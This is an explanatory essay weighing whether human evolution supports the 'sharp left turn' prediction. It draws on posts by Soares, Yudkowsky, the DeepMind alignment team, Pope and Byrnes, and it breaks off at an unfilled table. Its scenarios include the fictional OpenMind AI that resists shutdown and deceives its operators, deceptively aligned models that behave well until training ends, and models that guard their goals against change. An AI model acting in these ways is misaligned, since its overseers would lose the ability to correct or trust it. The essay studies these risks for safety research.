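# Is human evolution evidence for a sharp left turn in AI?

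## Background: evolution and gradient descent as search processes

The *sharp left turn* is a predicted transition in which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, but its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend, does not. The prediction combines the jump claim, that abilities will rise abruptly and across many domains, with the alignment-failure claim, that alignment that worked before the jump will stop working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), with human evolution as the main example. Whether human evolution is evidence for it has been disputed ever since.

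The answer affects how reassuring tests on current models should be. Developers check whether a model follows instructions, accepts shutdown and answers moral questions well, and they hope that the methods used to train a model that passes will also work on the next one. If human evolution is a guide, those methods may fail on a later model without warning. Soares expects early systems to improve on various measures of alignment and thereby build "a false sense of security". If human evolution is not a guide, a sharp left turn could still happen for another reason, but the prediction would need different support, and the behavior of actual AI systems would count for more.

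Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong of the AI laboratory DeepMind broke the claim into parts in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022). The alignment researcher Quintin Pope attributed the jump in human abilities to culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, later reviewed both sides of the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

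All of them treat evolution and AI training as search processes, meaning procedures that make changes and build on the ones that score better.

### Gradient descent

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, passes data through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word *parameters* for the weights and similar numbers that a model learns from data. Engineers do not write these numbers by hand. They set up a training procedure that finds them, usually some version of gradient descent:

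1. The model makes a prediction for an example in the training data.
2. A *loss function* turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into a single number. Lower is better.
3. Calculus gives the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly.
4. Every parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again.

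Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the last step as s → s − η∇L. Here s is the full list of parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input by w. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so w should be 3. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2, misses by 4, and has a squared-error loss of 16. The gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step is smaller, 0.48, and brings the loss to about 2.1. The steps keep shrinking as w approaches 3. Training a large language model applies the same rule to billions of parameters at once. Each step usually computes the gradient from a random batch of examples, which is why the method is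 called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

SGD adjusts parameters and selects only for low loss on the training examples. Developers typically train language models in stages. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Post-training then refines its behavior, often with a reward based on people's ratings of its answers. Much of today's alignment training happens in post-training, and it too works by changing parameters.

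### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970, and Arthur takes them as a starting point. Individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. While all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes.

The peppered moth is the textbook case of natural selection. It has a pale form and a dark form, and by day it rests on tree bark, where birds hunt it. Dark moths became common when the industrial revolution covered the bark with soot. They have rapidly become rare again since 1970, as the bark has become cleaner, as Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. Some critics doubted that birds were responsible, so the biologist Michael Majerus ran further field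 experiments to meet their objections. His results supported bird predation as the cause.

If 10 moths in 100 are dark, and dark moths leave 12 surviving offspring for every 10 left by the same number of pale moths, about 11.8% of the next generation will be dark. Biologists would call this advantage a selection coefficient, s, of 0.2. Arthur gives the change in the dark share, p, over one generation as sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). This formula leaves out the fact that moths carry two copies of each gene. At s = 0.2, the dark form would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 50 generations, spreading fastest in the middle of that period. Real values for the moth are of similar size. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*, a study of another insect, collects several of them. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated 0.332 in favor of the dark form during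 its rise, and later measurements at 26 British locations averaged 0.113 against it during its decline.

Natural selection changes how common each gene variant is in a population, not the color of any individual moth. It selects for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which means success at passing on one's genes, counting copies carried by relatives. For example, a bird breaks even if it gives up one chick of its own and this helps its full sister raise two more. Through common descent, the bird shares half its genes with its own chick and, on average, a quarter with each of its sister's.

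Fitness, unlike a training loss, is also relative. The average across a species is fixed by definition, as Byrnes notes, so an individual can do better only in comparison with others, whereas many models can all reduce their loss at the same time. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether humanity as a whole has maximized its fitness in the way a developer asks whether a model has minimized its loss.

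### How close the two searches are

Both procedures are powerful because they keep partial gains. Arthur illustrates this with a thought experiment from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a combination lock has 23 letter wheels and opens on one phrase. Someone spinning all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase, but about ten minutes if they could fix each wheel as soon as it showed the right letter.

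Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes a step of either evolution or gradient descent with the same equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here Δθ is the change in a set of traits or parameters, and f is the slope of performance, meaning how much performance improves as each trait or parameter changes. M rescales the movement, b covers extras such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For a population, M is the variation that already exists among its members, so if every moth is pale, predation by birds cannot darken the population until a dark mutant appears. In plain gradient descent, M is constant and f is the gradient. Frank says explicitly that the equation is a way of dividing change into components, not an empirical hypothesis. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites more specific results: a 2021 proof that random mutation of a network's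 weights approximates gradient descent with added noise, and work by Kucharavy and colleagues that derives SGD as the limit of a model from population genetics.

Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that mutations arise regardless of whether they help and are selected afterwards, while the gradient sets the direction of each update before it is made. Arthur compares gradient descent with selective breeding, in which a breeder controls the variation. Natural selection also acts on many organisms at once, while SGD normally updates a single model.

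So the algebra gives good reason to compare a step of evolution with a step of training. But it doesn't show what kind of thing either search produces, and the debate over the sharp left turn is mostly about that.

### Outer and inner optimizers

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and a network it produces may also be one, for example if the network predicts the outcomes of several plans and chooses the best. In that case, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network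 the mesa-optimizer. The plainer names are *outer optimizer* and *inner optimizer*.

The training process and the model it trains can each have their own objective. Programmers choose the training process's objective, the outer one, when they write the loss or reward. The model's inner objective is whatever happened to give good results during training.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how an outer search can produce an inner optimizer with a different objective. Natural selection is the outer optimizer, and its objective is inclusive genetic fitness. Most of the organisms it produces, such as plants, follow built-in responses and do not search. Human brains do search, since people form plans and compare them. Yet people rarely care how common their gene variants are in the population, and some decide to have no children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the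 comparison only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. A single case can show that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or whether gradient descent is likely to produce it.

Usage varies a little. For Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a program that has learned to play Pac-Man is the inner algorithm, and the learning procedure that keeps editing it is the outer algorithm, whether or not the Pac-Man player itself runs any search. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

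A model *generalizes* when it keeps working in situations that differ from those in its training. Its abilities and aims can generalize separately, as in a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. The developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to a door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same rewards during training, so the developers cannot tell from the training record which aim the agent learned.

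Current alignment methods are vulnerable to this problem because developers can reinforce good behavior only in situations that occur in training, and must hope that it extends to other situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a central challenge of the field, and points to another gap, between a language model that answers questions and the same model acting as an agent with tools.

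### Two ways to map evolution onto AI training

Humans complicate the comparison because they learn in more than one way. *Within-lifetime learning* is what one brain learns between birth and death. Genes don't pass it on, so the children of a woman who learns to read must still learn to read themselves. *Cultural transmission* is the passing of learned knowledge to others by imitation, teaching, language or writing, and it lets some of what a person learns outlast them. Neither process fits obviously into a two-level scheme, and people who compare evolution with AI disagree about where within-lifetime learning belongs.

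| In biology | Evolution as AI training | Genome as training code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | At most, a search over a few settings of the code |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The code that engineers write to train and run the model |
| Innate drives, such as hunger | Part of what training produced | The reward function that engineers write |
| Within-lifetime learning | What the finished model does when in use | The training run |
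| Adult human | The trained model | The trained model |

The first mapping is older and more common. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) uses it outside the AI debate, matching an organism's genes to a network's weights and its bodily traits to the momentary states of the network's units. According to Byrnes, using this mapping to forecast how people will build AGI commits one to three claims. First, an automated outer search finds the inner algorithm. Second, the outer search does most of the design work, so engineers may have no idea how the result works. Third, the finished inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without further generations of natural selection.

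Byrnes prefers the second mapping, in which engineers play the role of evolution and a human life corresponds to one training run. This mapping is clearly better at matching where knowledge is stored, because a language model's parameters contain what it knows of French or chemistry, while a human genome contains neither and every child has to learn them from the start. The mapping fits less well after training, since adults keep learning but developers commonly freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. Byrnes therefore thinks AGI will probably have to keep learning as it works, which would make it more like a human than a frozen model is.

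The mapping also determines what the modern world corresponds to. If evolution was the training, it happened in our ancestors' environments, so a person living with supermarkets and contraceptives corresponds to a trained model in an unfamiliar environment. The same person corresponds to a new model trained on new data if, as Pope holds, each lifetime is a training run.

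## Soares's 2022 argument from human evolution

The idea at the center of Soares's argument is that training corrects an AI's beliefs much more reliably than its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published this idea slightly earlier, in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone.

An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss, and gradient descent changes the parameters responsible. Yudkowsky describes this by saying that reality "hits back". The correction also tends to hold in new situations, because factual questions have something close to a single right answer, and an AI that moves toward it does better on almost every task.

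Training doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the goal produces the right behavior, as "reach something red" does in the maze example while every door is red. Developers could add blue doors to the training mazes, and the agent would then get less reward for pursuing the wrong goal. But Yudkowsky thinks they can't include the situations that matter most in training, because an AI able to overpower its developers would be too dangerous to train by trial and error. Its alignment therefore has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones.

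Yudkowsky points out that nobody could train a system to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

### The argument step by step

Soares calls this one of the most central technical challenges of alignment. His post is informal, and at the key point he says that he is summarizing his view "instead of arguing for it". He did not number his premises, though DeepMind researchers later made their own breakdown. The jump claim runs roughly as follows:

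1. Natural selection is the only search process known to have produced general intelligence.
2. The result was abrupt. Humans pulled far ahead of other animals in many areas, including some, such as rocketry, where natural selection had never favored the more skillful.
3. This was no fluke. Useful ways of thinking share a common structure, so a search that pushes far enough on many tasks will find them.
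4. AI training will therefore at some point produce a system that rapidly becomes capable far outside its training.

The alignment-failure claim adds five more steps:

5. Natural selection favored our ancestors for their fitness alone. They behaved in ways that served it, but out of drives such as hunger.
6. Once humans could understand fitness, they kept the drives and did not adopt fitness as a goal.
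7. No common structure pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers want.
8. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown and correction, and this works against the restraint that its developers trained into it.
9. Alignment that held before the jump will therefore fail when the jump comes, unless developers find a way to prevent it.

### How humans broke the trend

Soares expects that some team will one day have an AI that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. He thinks it probably won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first being selected over many generations for skill at rocket engineering. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the same point about astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.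 Human brains can do both, although neither played any part in the brain's evolution.

Soares gave his evidence for abruptness in reply to people who objected that a larger group, such as a government, would have a slightly weaker AI first and could use it to keep any single system from taking control of the future. He answered that the one real example of intelligence developing did not go so smoothly. With their machines, humans far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and the record on each measure rises sharply after our species arrives.

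Those three measures show how far human ability spread beyond anything natural selection rewarded, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it spread. Yudkowsky describes the human rise as taking about 50,000 years, with farming appearing after about 40,000. Fifty thousand years is around 2,000 generations, which is fast for natural selection. But nobody flew until the balloon flights of 1783, so humans had modern brains for nearly the whole period while their airspeed stayed at zero. Something besides the brain must have determined when it jumped.

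A commenter on Soares's post objected that no single person outcompeted the other animals. The human case therefore suggests that a large population of AIs could overtake humanity, not that one AI could. This distinction may matter less for AI than for people, since a company can run many copies of one model.

Soares's argument is about intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He does not assume *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI redesigns itself and the improved version does the same. That could cause a sharp left turn, but humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

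### The attractor well

Premise 3 is Soares's reason for expecting AI to repeat the human jump. An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Soares thinks good general abilities form "something like an attractor well" because an AI that learns to play games, write programs and plan experiments keeps getting the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares the common structure of these lessons to arithmetic, which is the same whatever people are adding up. Such an attractor would also explain how natural selection arrived at general intelligence without foresight.

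In this picture, a sharp left turn happens when the AI slides into the well. It doesn't have to slide far, since humans are much better than chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills even though they are still far from ideal reasoners.

The well does not determine what the AI is trying to achieve. A chess program shows how the same skill can serve different goals. The program looks ahead through possible moves, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search will make the program just as skilled at losing. Soares sees no comparable well that would draw an AI's goals toward those of its developers.

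In the comments on the post, one of its defenders compared general ability to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup. A ball that lands partway into either will roll to the bottom, but it is far more likely to land in the canyon. If something carrying a teacup falls into the canyon, the teacup will probably break.

Other readers doubted that the well exists, or that it contains everything the argument needs. One commenter looked for firm foundations of good reasoning in probability theory, the scientific method and elsewhere, and repeatedly found less than expected. Another accepted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals each have a structure, but asked why an AI should learn both at about the same time. Matter and energy are equivalent in physics, yet learning to harness huge amounts of energy did not teach people to make huge amounts of matter. By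 analogy, an AI could become superhuman at science well before it pursued any goal single-mindedly enough to resist shutdown. This seems to me a serious gap in the argument, because developers could use such an AI to work on alignment before the danger arrived.

### Why alignment would fail

Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not reason about inclusive genetic fitness, but an observer would have seen behavior that served it well. Their descendants can reason about it, and according to Soares this changed what they can do without changing what they want. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire their brains so that they eat only for the sake of reproduction.

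How far people have abandoned fitness is a separate factual question. Even on the account that Soares and Yudkowsky share, the timing fits Soares's argument poorly. Soares expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as abilities leap forward. In Yudkowsky's chronology, human behavior still served fitness after the introduction of farming and stopped doing so much later, when contraception and other new technology arrived in a quick burst. Yudkowsky finds this more worrying, because a developer watching a similar process would see a long period of apparent success and then many problems at about the same time.

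The argument needs premise 8 to explain why an AI would resist its developers, since unchanged drives alone would not make it do so. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, or, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky compares training a capable AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give the desired answer on problems like those in training, but on unfamiliar ones it will probably follow its general grasp of arithmetic. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without also trying to cause it.

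Human evolution provides little evidence about corrigibility, since natural selection never trained anyone to accept being switched off. Natural selection also never aimed at alignment, and a commenter argued that this alone could explain the poor result. The reply was that natural selection didn't plan for abilities either, yet human abilities generalized well enough to get people to the Moon. This is a fair reason to think that abilities generalize more easily than goals under a blind search. It doesn't settle what happens when the people running the search can inspect the results and change the training, and Soares concedes that this gives humans a better chance than natural selection had.

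### The OpenMind example

Soares illustrates the whole sequence with a fictional company called OpenMind. It trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, and they learn to pursue an objective that the staff describe in English. The company then adds several kinds of safety training:

- Certain characters in the games have the authority to remove the AI, and the AI learns to let them.
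- The AI learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice in keeping its impact low.
- It learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an opponent of its operator, as accurately as any other kind of question.
- It learns not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely.

All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but the shutdown training fails. The AI now wants to avoid shutdown and will deceive its operators where that helps.

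As with the maze agent, the staff could not tell from training whether the AI deferred to people or had only learned what to do when a certain character appeared in a game. OpenMind is a story whose ending Soares chose, so it shows what the prediction means in practice but adds no evidence that a real system would behave this way.

In a follow-up post of July 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares answers the objection that OpenMind could just continue training. According to this objection, if every update makes the AI a little more capable and a little better at pursuing the right objective, its abilities and goals should improve together. Soares replies that this assumes all of the AI's gains come from training. He expects an AI to pick up many abilities in other ways, just as people owe many of theirs to culture and textbooks rather than their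 genes. An AI that built up knowledge in this way could gain abilities without any update to its goals.

### Three objections left open

Soares lists three common replies to his use of human evolution:

- Natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer.
- Humans may not have risen so sharply above the evolutionary trend.
- The human advantage may have come simply from the invention of culture, in which case nothing that arises within our existing culture could beat us in the same way.

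Soares declines to argue with any of them and says only that not believing in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That may justify investigating the problem, but it gives no reason to think the problem is real.

The reply about culture is the most damaging of the three because it offers a different cause for the jump. In the follow-up post, Soares accepts that the explosion of human technological knowledge accumulated in culture and not in genes. The remaining dispute is whether an AI that starts with most of human culture in its training data could go through a similar explosion of its own. Pope's 2023 reply depends on this point.

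### Whether anyone could test the claim

Soares is not reassured when AI systems answer moral questions well, because he expects them to do so before a sharp left turn. In his analogy, chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands fitness. He admits that, inconveniently, people who are skeptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived.

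Soares names three things that could change his mind. The first is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the model. The second is AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he does not specify the thresholds and hopes to know them when he sees them. The third is full superintelligence without a sharp left turn, which would certainly convince him, but too late to be useful.

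In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easily developers would get today's language models to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along. The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the question, but their complaint still deserves an answer.

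Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50% credence in a coming sharp left turn, and expects models to answer moral questions well with a probability of 95% if no turn is coming and 90% if one is. Good answers then lower the credence only to about 49%, so Soares can fairly call them weak evidence. But if the theory had originally implied just a 50% chance of good answers, they would lower the credence to about 34%. Barnett and colleagues are in effect complaining that the 90% was chosen after the good answers came in.

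Soares's prediction is hard to test as a whole because he didn't state a threshold that would count against it early enough to be useful. Its parts are easier to test. Researchers can check whether training on different tasks produces similar skills but different goals, and whether training a model to accept shutdown becomes less reliable as the model grows more capable.

### What would stand without evolution

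Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 describe the human past. The theoretical premises, which do not mention it, are that useful thinking has a common structure (3), that nothing similar steers a system toward the intended goals (7), and that capable systems have a reason to avoid shutdown (8). Some people who accept the argument say that evolution was never their reason. Ronny Fernandez, whom a commenter on the post quotes, likes comparisons with human evolution only as illustrations. His reason is that ideal agency has a short description while human values and corrigibility do not, so a search is much more likely to find a capable agent than one that people would be glad to have built.

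A later review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, also makes the case without relying on evolution. It describes a network in training as a loose collection of rules of thumb that together pursue some goals. Gradient descent strengthens the parts that are best at achieving things over the long term, until something more like a single agent takes over. This agent has to perform well in training, but it need not share the goals the collection seemed to have. The reviewer admits that they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well, so this is only a possible mechanism.

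The claim that alignment will fail therefore has some support apart from the human case, but the claim that ability will jump has less. A common structure in useful thinking is a reason to expect AI systems to gain general ability eventually, but they could gain it slowly. The review suggests that the change might resemble *grokking*, in which a network that has memorized its training examples abruptly learns the general rule. Soares relies on human history as evidence for a jump that is both sudden and broad. The speed matters a great deal because, as another commenter pointed out, if ability grew gradually, developers could correct alignment failures as they appeared and keep alignment in step with ability.

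## How DeepMind researchers restated the claim

Soares described a jump in ability that was both broad and sudden. When the DeepMind researchers restated his argument in August 2022, they still required breadth but made suddenness optional. Krakovna had found the original worrying but vague, and members of the DeepMind team had read it in different ways. Soares's argument also relied on the comparison with human evolution without explaining how something similar could happen in a machine learning system. The team wanted to clarify the claim because they would have had a reason to change their research if a sharp left turn was likely.

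### Three claims and two optional ones

Vika and colleagues (Krakovna posts under the name Vika) divided the argument as follows:

- Claim 1: An AI system's abilities generalize far. It performs impressively in many domains that its training did not target, without extra tuning for them.
- Claim 1a (optional): Its abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): They generalize in a discrete transition and not continuously.
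- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition, so developers need techniques of a different kind.
- Claim 3: People cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

Such a catastrophe requires Claims 1, 2 and 3 to all be true. Nobody is going to train an AI specifically to overpower humanity, so without Claim 1 the AI would probably lack the ability to do so. Without Claim 2 it would be very capable but still do what its developers intended, and without Claim 3 the developers would stop it or fix it in time.

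Claims 1a and 1b only raise the risk. An abrupt change makes Claim 3 more likely, since people may not notice it before it is over. But Claim 3 could also come true if the change were slow and people saw the problem but made too little progress on it.

Some invented numbers show how much speed could matter. Suppose Claim 1 has a probability of 80%, and Claim 2 has a probability of 50% if Claim 1 is true. Suppose also that people would fail to intervene 80% of the time if the change was abrupt, but 30% of the time if it was gradual. The overall risk is then 32% with an abrupt change and 12% with a gradual one.

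Claims 1, 1a and 1b divide the jump claim into parts, and Claim 2 is the alignment-failure claim. The split is not quite clean, because Claims 2 and 3 both refer to "this transition" even though Claim 1b, which says there is a distinct transition, is optional. Krakovna also described the first claim as a rapid phase transition when she summarized the argument aloud. If abilities grow gradually, the "transition" must be the whole period in which AI goes from harmless to dangerous. Claim 2 is then much less alarming, since developers would have time to replace failing techniques.

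Readers also disagreed about whether humans satisfy Claim 1. One commenter said that it depends on what counts as a new domain. In the commenter's example, people who learned to crawl on hardwood floors can crawl on carpet, but people who learned to hunt fly larvae need more training to hunt big game. Another participant accepted humans as evidence that someone could build a machine with such general abilities, but pointed out that the argument also depends on developers being likely to find and build one. To support that step, the DeepMind group cited Yudkowsky's view that general intelligence has a simple core, which is much the same idea as Soares's attractor well. On this account, human evolution is evidence about AI only if the same core explains both human and AI abilities.

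### How abilities could outrun training

The group's main idea about Claim 1 was that an AI's abilities will generalize far if it does some of its learning or reasoning outside the process that trained it. They compared this to human culture, which changes outside genetic evolution and much faster than genes do. The cultural explanation of the human jump was therefore part of the case for a sharp left turn eight months before Pope used it to argue against one.

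For example, an AI could write documents to itself about what it had learned, or search for the prompts that make it perform best. These improvements would be stored in text rather than in the AI's parameters, so alignment training would not directly affect them.

Developers might also give a model a memory. Its knowledge would then grow as it worked, perhaps up to a critical point, and alignment methods would seem to work until then. Even without a memory, a model might accumulate knowledge through its outputs, because people use them and they affect what the model sees later. For example, a coding model may come across its own notes in a program it wrote the month before.

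A third possibility is that the model starts to use its thinking time better. For example, it might read an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field. The computing power that used to give it the equivalent of a day's thought might then give it a week's, and a safety scheme designed for the slower model could fail.

The change could also come from SGD itself. A network may at first rely on separate rules of thumb for each kind of task. If SGD then finds a general procedure for learning new tasks, known as a *meta-learning* algorithm, it could replace the rules of thumb and greatly speed up learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested several related routes, including a search that runs inside the model and an AI that delegates work to other AIs.

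None of these routes has to be abrupt, since a library of notes can grow a page at a time. For Claim 1b, the group proposed an overhang, in which an AI's skills may improve steadily while one missing skill prevents it from using them well. For example, an assistant might write good code and plan sensibly but lose track of any project longer than a day. Once it learned to keep proper records, it could suddenly finish month-long projects, even though its coding and planning were no better than before.

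The group's example of a missing skill was *situational awareness*, a model's understanding that it is an AI and of how its developers train and use it. A model that gained this understanding could consider its own position when planning. They also compared an overhang to few-shot prompting, in which a user includes a few worked examples in the prompt and the model does a task it had seemed unable to do. The model already had the ability, and the right prompt releases it without any gradient update, so alignment methods that work through such updates would not have a chance to take effect.

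It is less clear that the language model itself could take a sharp left turn. In an exchange about this, Krakovna distinguished a model that only predicts text from the characters it simulates. A character could suddenly become more capable and, for instance, think of better plans for taking over. She thought the predictor itself would probably not become misaligned, because its only objective is the next prediction. But she added that developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which gives the model itself an incentive to act like an agent.

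These are possible mechanisms, with no estimate of how likely or how large any of them would be. The list also covers why abilities would spread much more fully than why alignment would fail. A reviewer complained in *Sharp Left Turn* that people in the field kept missing this second part of Soares's post, which concerns the specific dynamics that break alignment as abilities generalize. The complaint was not about DeepMind in particular, but it fits part 1, which left the mechanisms for Claim 2 to a later post.

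### A plan that relies on the model

In that post, published in November 2022, the group asked how developers could get through a sharp left turn if one was going to happen. The most promising plan they knew of was to find a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to preserve those goals as its abilities grew. The plan could still work even if developers' own techniques stopped working during the transition, as Claim 2 predicts.

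The first step is to find such a model. It should acquire good goals first and situational awareness second, because a model with bad goals that knows it is in training has a reason to behave well until training ends. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. The group suggested a procedure for the search:

- If the model has situational awareness but no goals, start again.
- If it has bad goals or shows early signs of deception, start again.
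- If a jump in ability is approaching and the model does not have good goals, start again.
- If it has good goals but no situational awareness, train it to have situational awareness.

Developers can follow these rules only if they can tell what a model's goals are. The group admitted that *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, was still at the level of understanding how a model stores simple facts. They also thought deceptive models might greatly outnumber models with good goals, and that a developer who kept starting again could throw away a good one by mistake.

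People disagree about whether training tends to produce bad goals. In a discussion under Ramana Kumar's post *will capabilities generalise more*, one side argued that nobody has found a source of feedback whose scores would be safe to maximize, and that there probably isn't one. The other side replied that feedback changes an AI without necessarily making it pursue high scores. A model that gets negative feedback for lying might learn to be honest wherever a human would lie, or it might learn something completely alien. If this is right, the danger of a model maximizing a flawed score is less certain, but it is also harder to predict what the model will want.

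The second step is for the model to keep its goals. It has the same reason to try that Soares gives for expecting an AI to resist correction, except that here the goal is a good one. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* relies on the same incentive. According to that post, an inner optimizer would protect its goal and work out what the goal really means in an unfamiliar setting. The post's list of open problems includes specifying a good goal formally and getting that goal into a system before the turn.

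A model that wants to keep its goals also needs the ability to do so. The group thought a model might learn to reflect on its goals before it became good at planning in general, because predicting how a goal might change is easier than achieving it. For example, many people who aren't especially good planners can guess that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model that foresaw damage to its goals could avoid the new ways of thinking that would cause it.

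The argument for danger does not require Claim 1a, but if the claim is true, the plan probably fails. All abilities would arrive together, so the model would gain the ability to reflect on goals only during the sharp left turn and could not prepare.

### Human history as a reason for hope

Soares took human history to show that a mind can become more intelligent without its goals coming to match the objective of the process that made it. The DeepMind group drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Humans became far more capable when they developed language and writing but kept their values, so perhaps an AI could keep its values too.

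People's drives have not changed, which is worrying if natural selection represents the developer, but reassuring for a developer who has already given a model good goals.

The group was unsure how strong this evidence was. After language appeared, natural selection may have kept favoring people who cared about relationships and social status, which would have preserved those values without anyone trying to protect them. This objection is strong because the plan needs a model that can deliberately preserve its goals, and an AI that gained abilities outside training would have no similar pressure keeping its goals in place.

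The group also used humans to judge how precisely an AI's goals would have to be preserved. An *expected utility maximizer* ranks all outcomes on one consistent scale and always picks the action with the best average result. If a sharp left turn produced one, its goals would have to fall within a small set acceptable to people. Humans became more goal-directed as they became better planners, but many of their preferences are still inconsistent. If full consistency is as hard for AI as it has been for people, a small error in its goals might do less harm. This argument again generalizes from one species, and humans are not the product of gradient descent.

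### Old goals in new situations

The most serious objection to the plan came from a commenter, who said that the group had missed the main way in which a sharp left turn goes wrong. The AI keeps its old goals rather than adopting new ones, but as it becomes more capable, the best way to achieve them is no longer what people want. A model that preserved such goals perfectly would still be dangerous, just as the maze agent could keep its goal of reaching red things and still miss the blue doors.

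Krakovna answered that she counted generalizing a goal correctly as part of preserving it, and agreed that this was a significant challenge for the plan. She expected a model that was sufficiently committed to helping people to ask for feedback when its old concepts no longer fit the world. In a later comment she repeated that an aligned model would want to keep its goals but would need some help from people to generalize them correctly. A second reply on the group's behalf conceded that the plan ignores the problem by assuming that the model's goals are good, and that a lot depends on this assumption.

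Krakovna's answer works for a model that wants to help people and knows it may misunderstand them, but not for one that has learned a slightly different goal, such as winning people's approval, because that model has no reason to ask whether approval was what people really wanted. Other readers discussed the same problem using the example of a trading program that learns to maximize money. One suggested that the program could be perfectly safe if it noticed that money was only a stand-in for satisfying people's preferences. Another replied that the program would still have to choose between money and preferences, and it had been trained to make money.

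If the objection is right, most alignment work has to happen before the transition. A team that expects a sharp left turn has a reason to test how a model's goals generalize long before the model is capable enough that mistakes could do serious harm. One commenter went too far in concluding that the idea of a sharp left turn would then make little difference to what developers should do.

### What the DeepMind team thought of the arguments

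In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team also rated the arguments in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Part 1 cites four of his points to support its claims. The table shows the team's overall reaction to each point and the number of ratings that came with a written comment.

| Claim | Point in *AGI Ruin* | Overall reaction | Ratings with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
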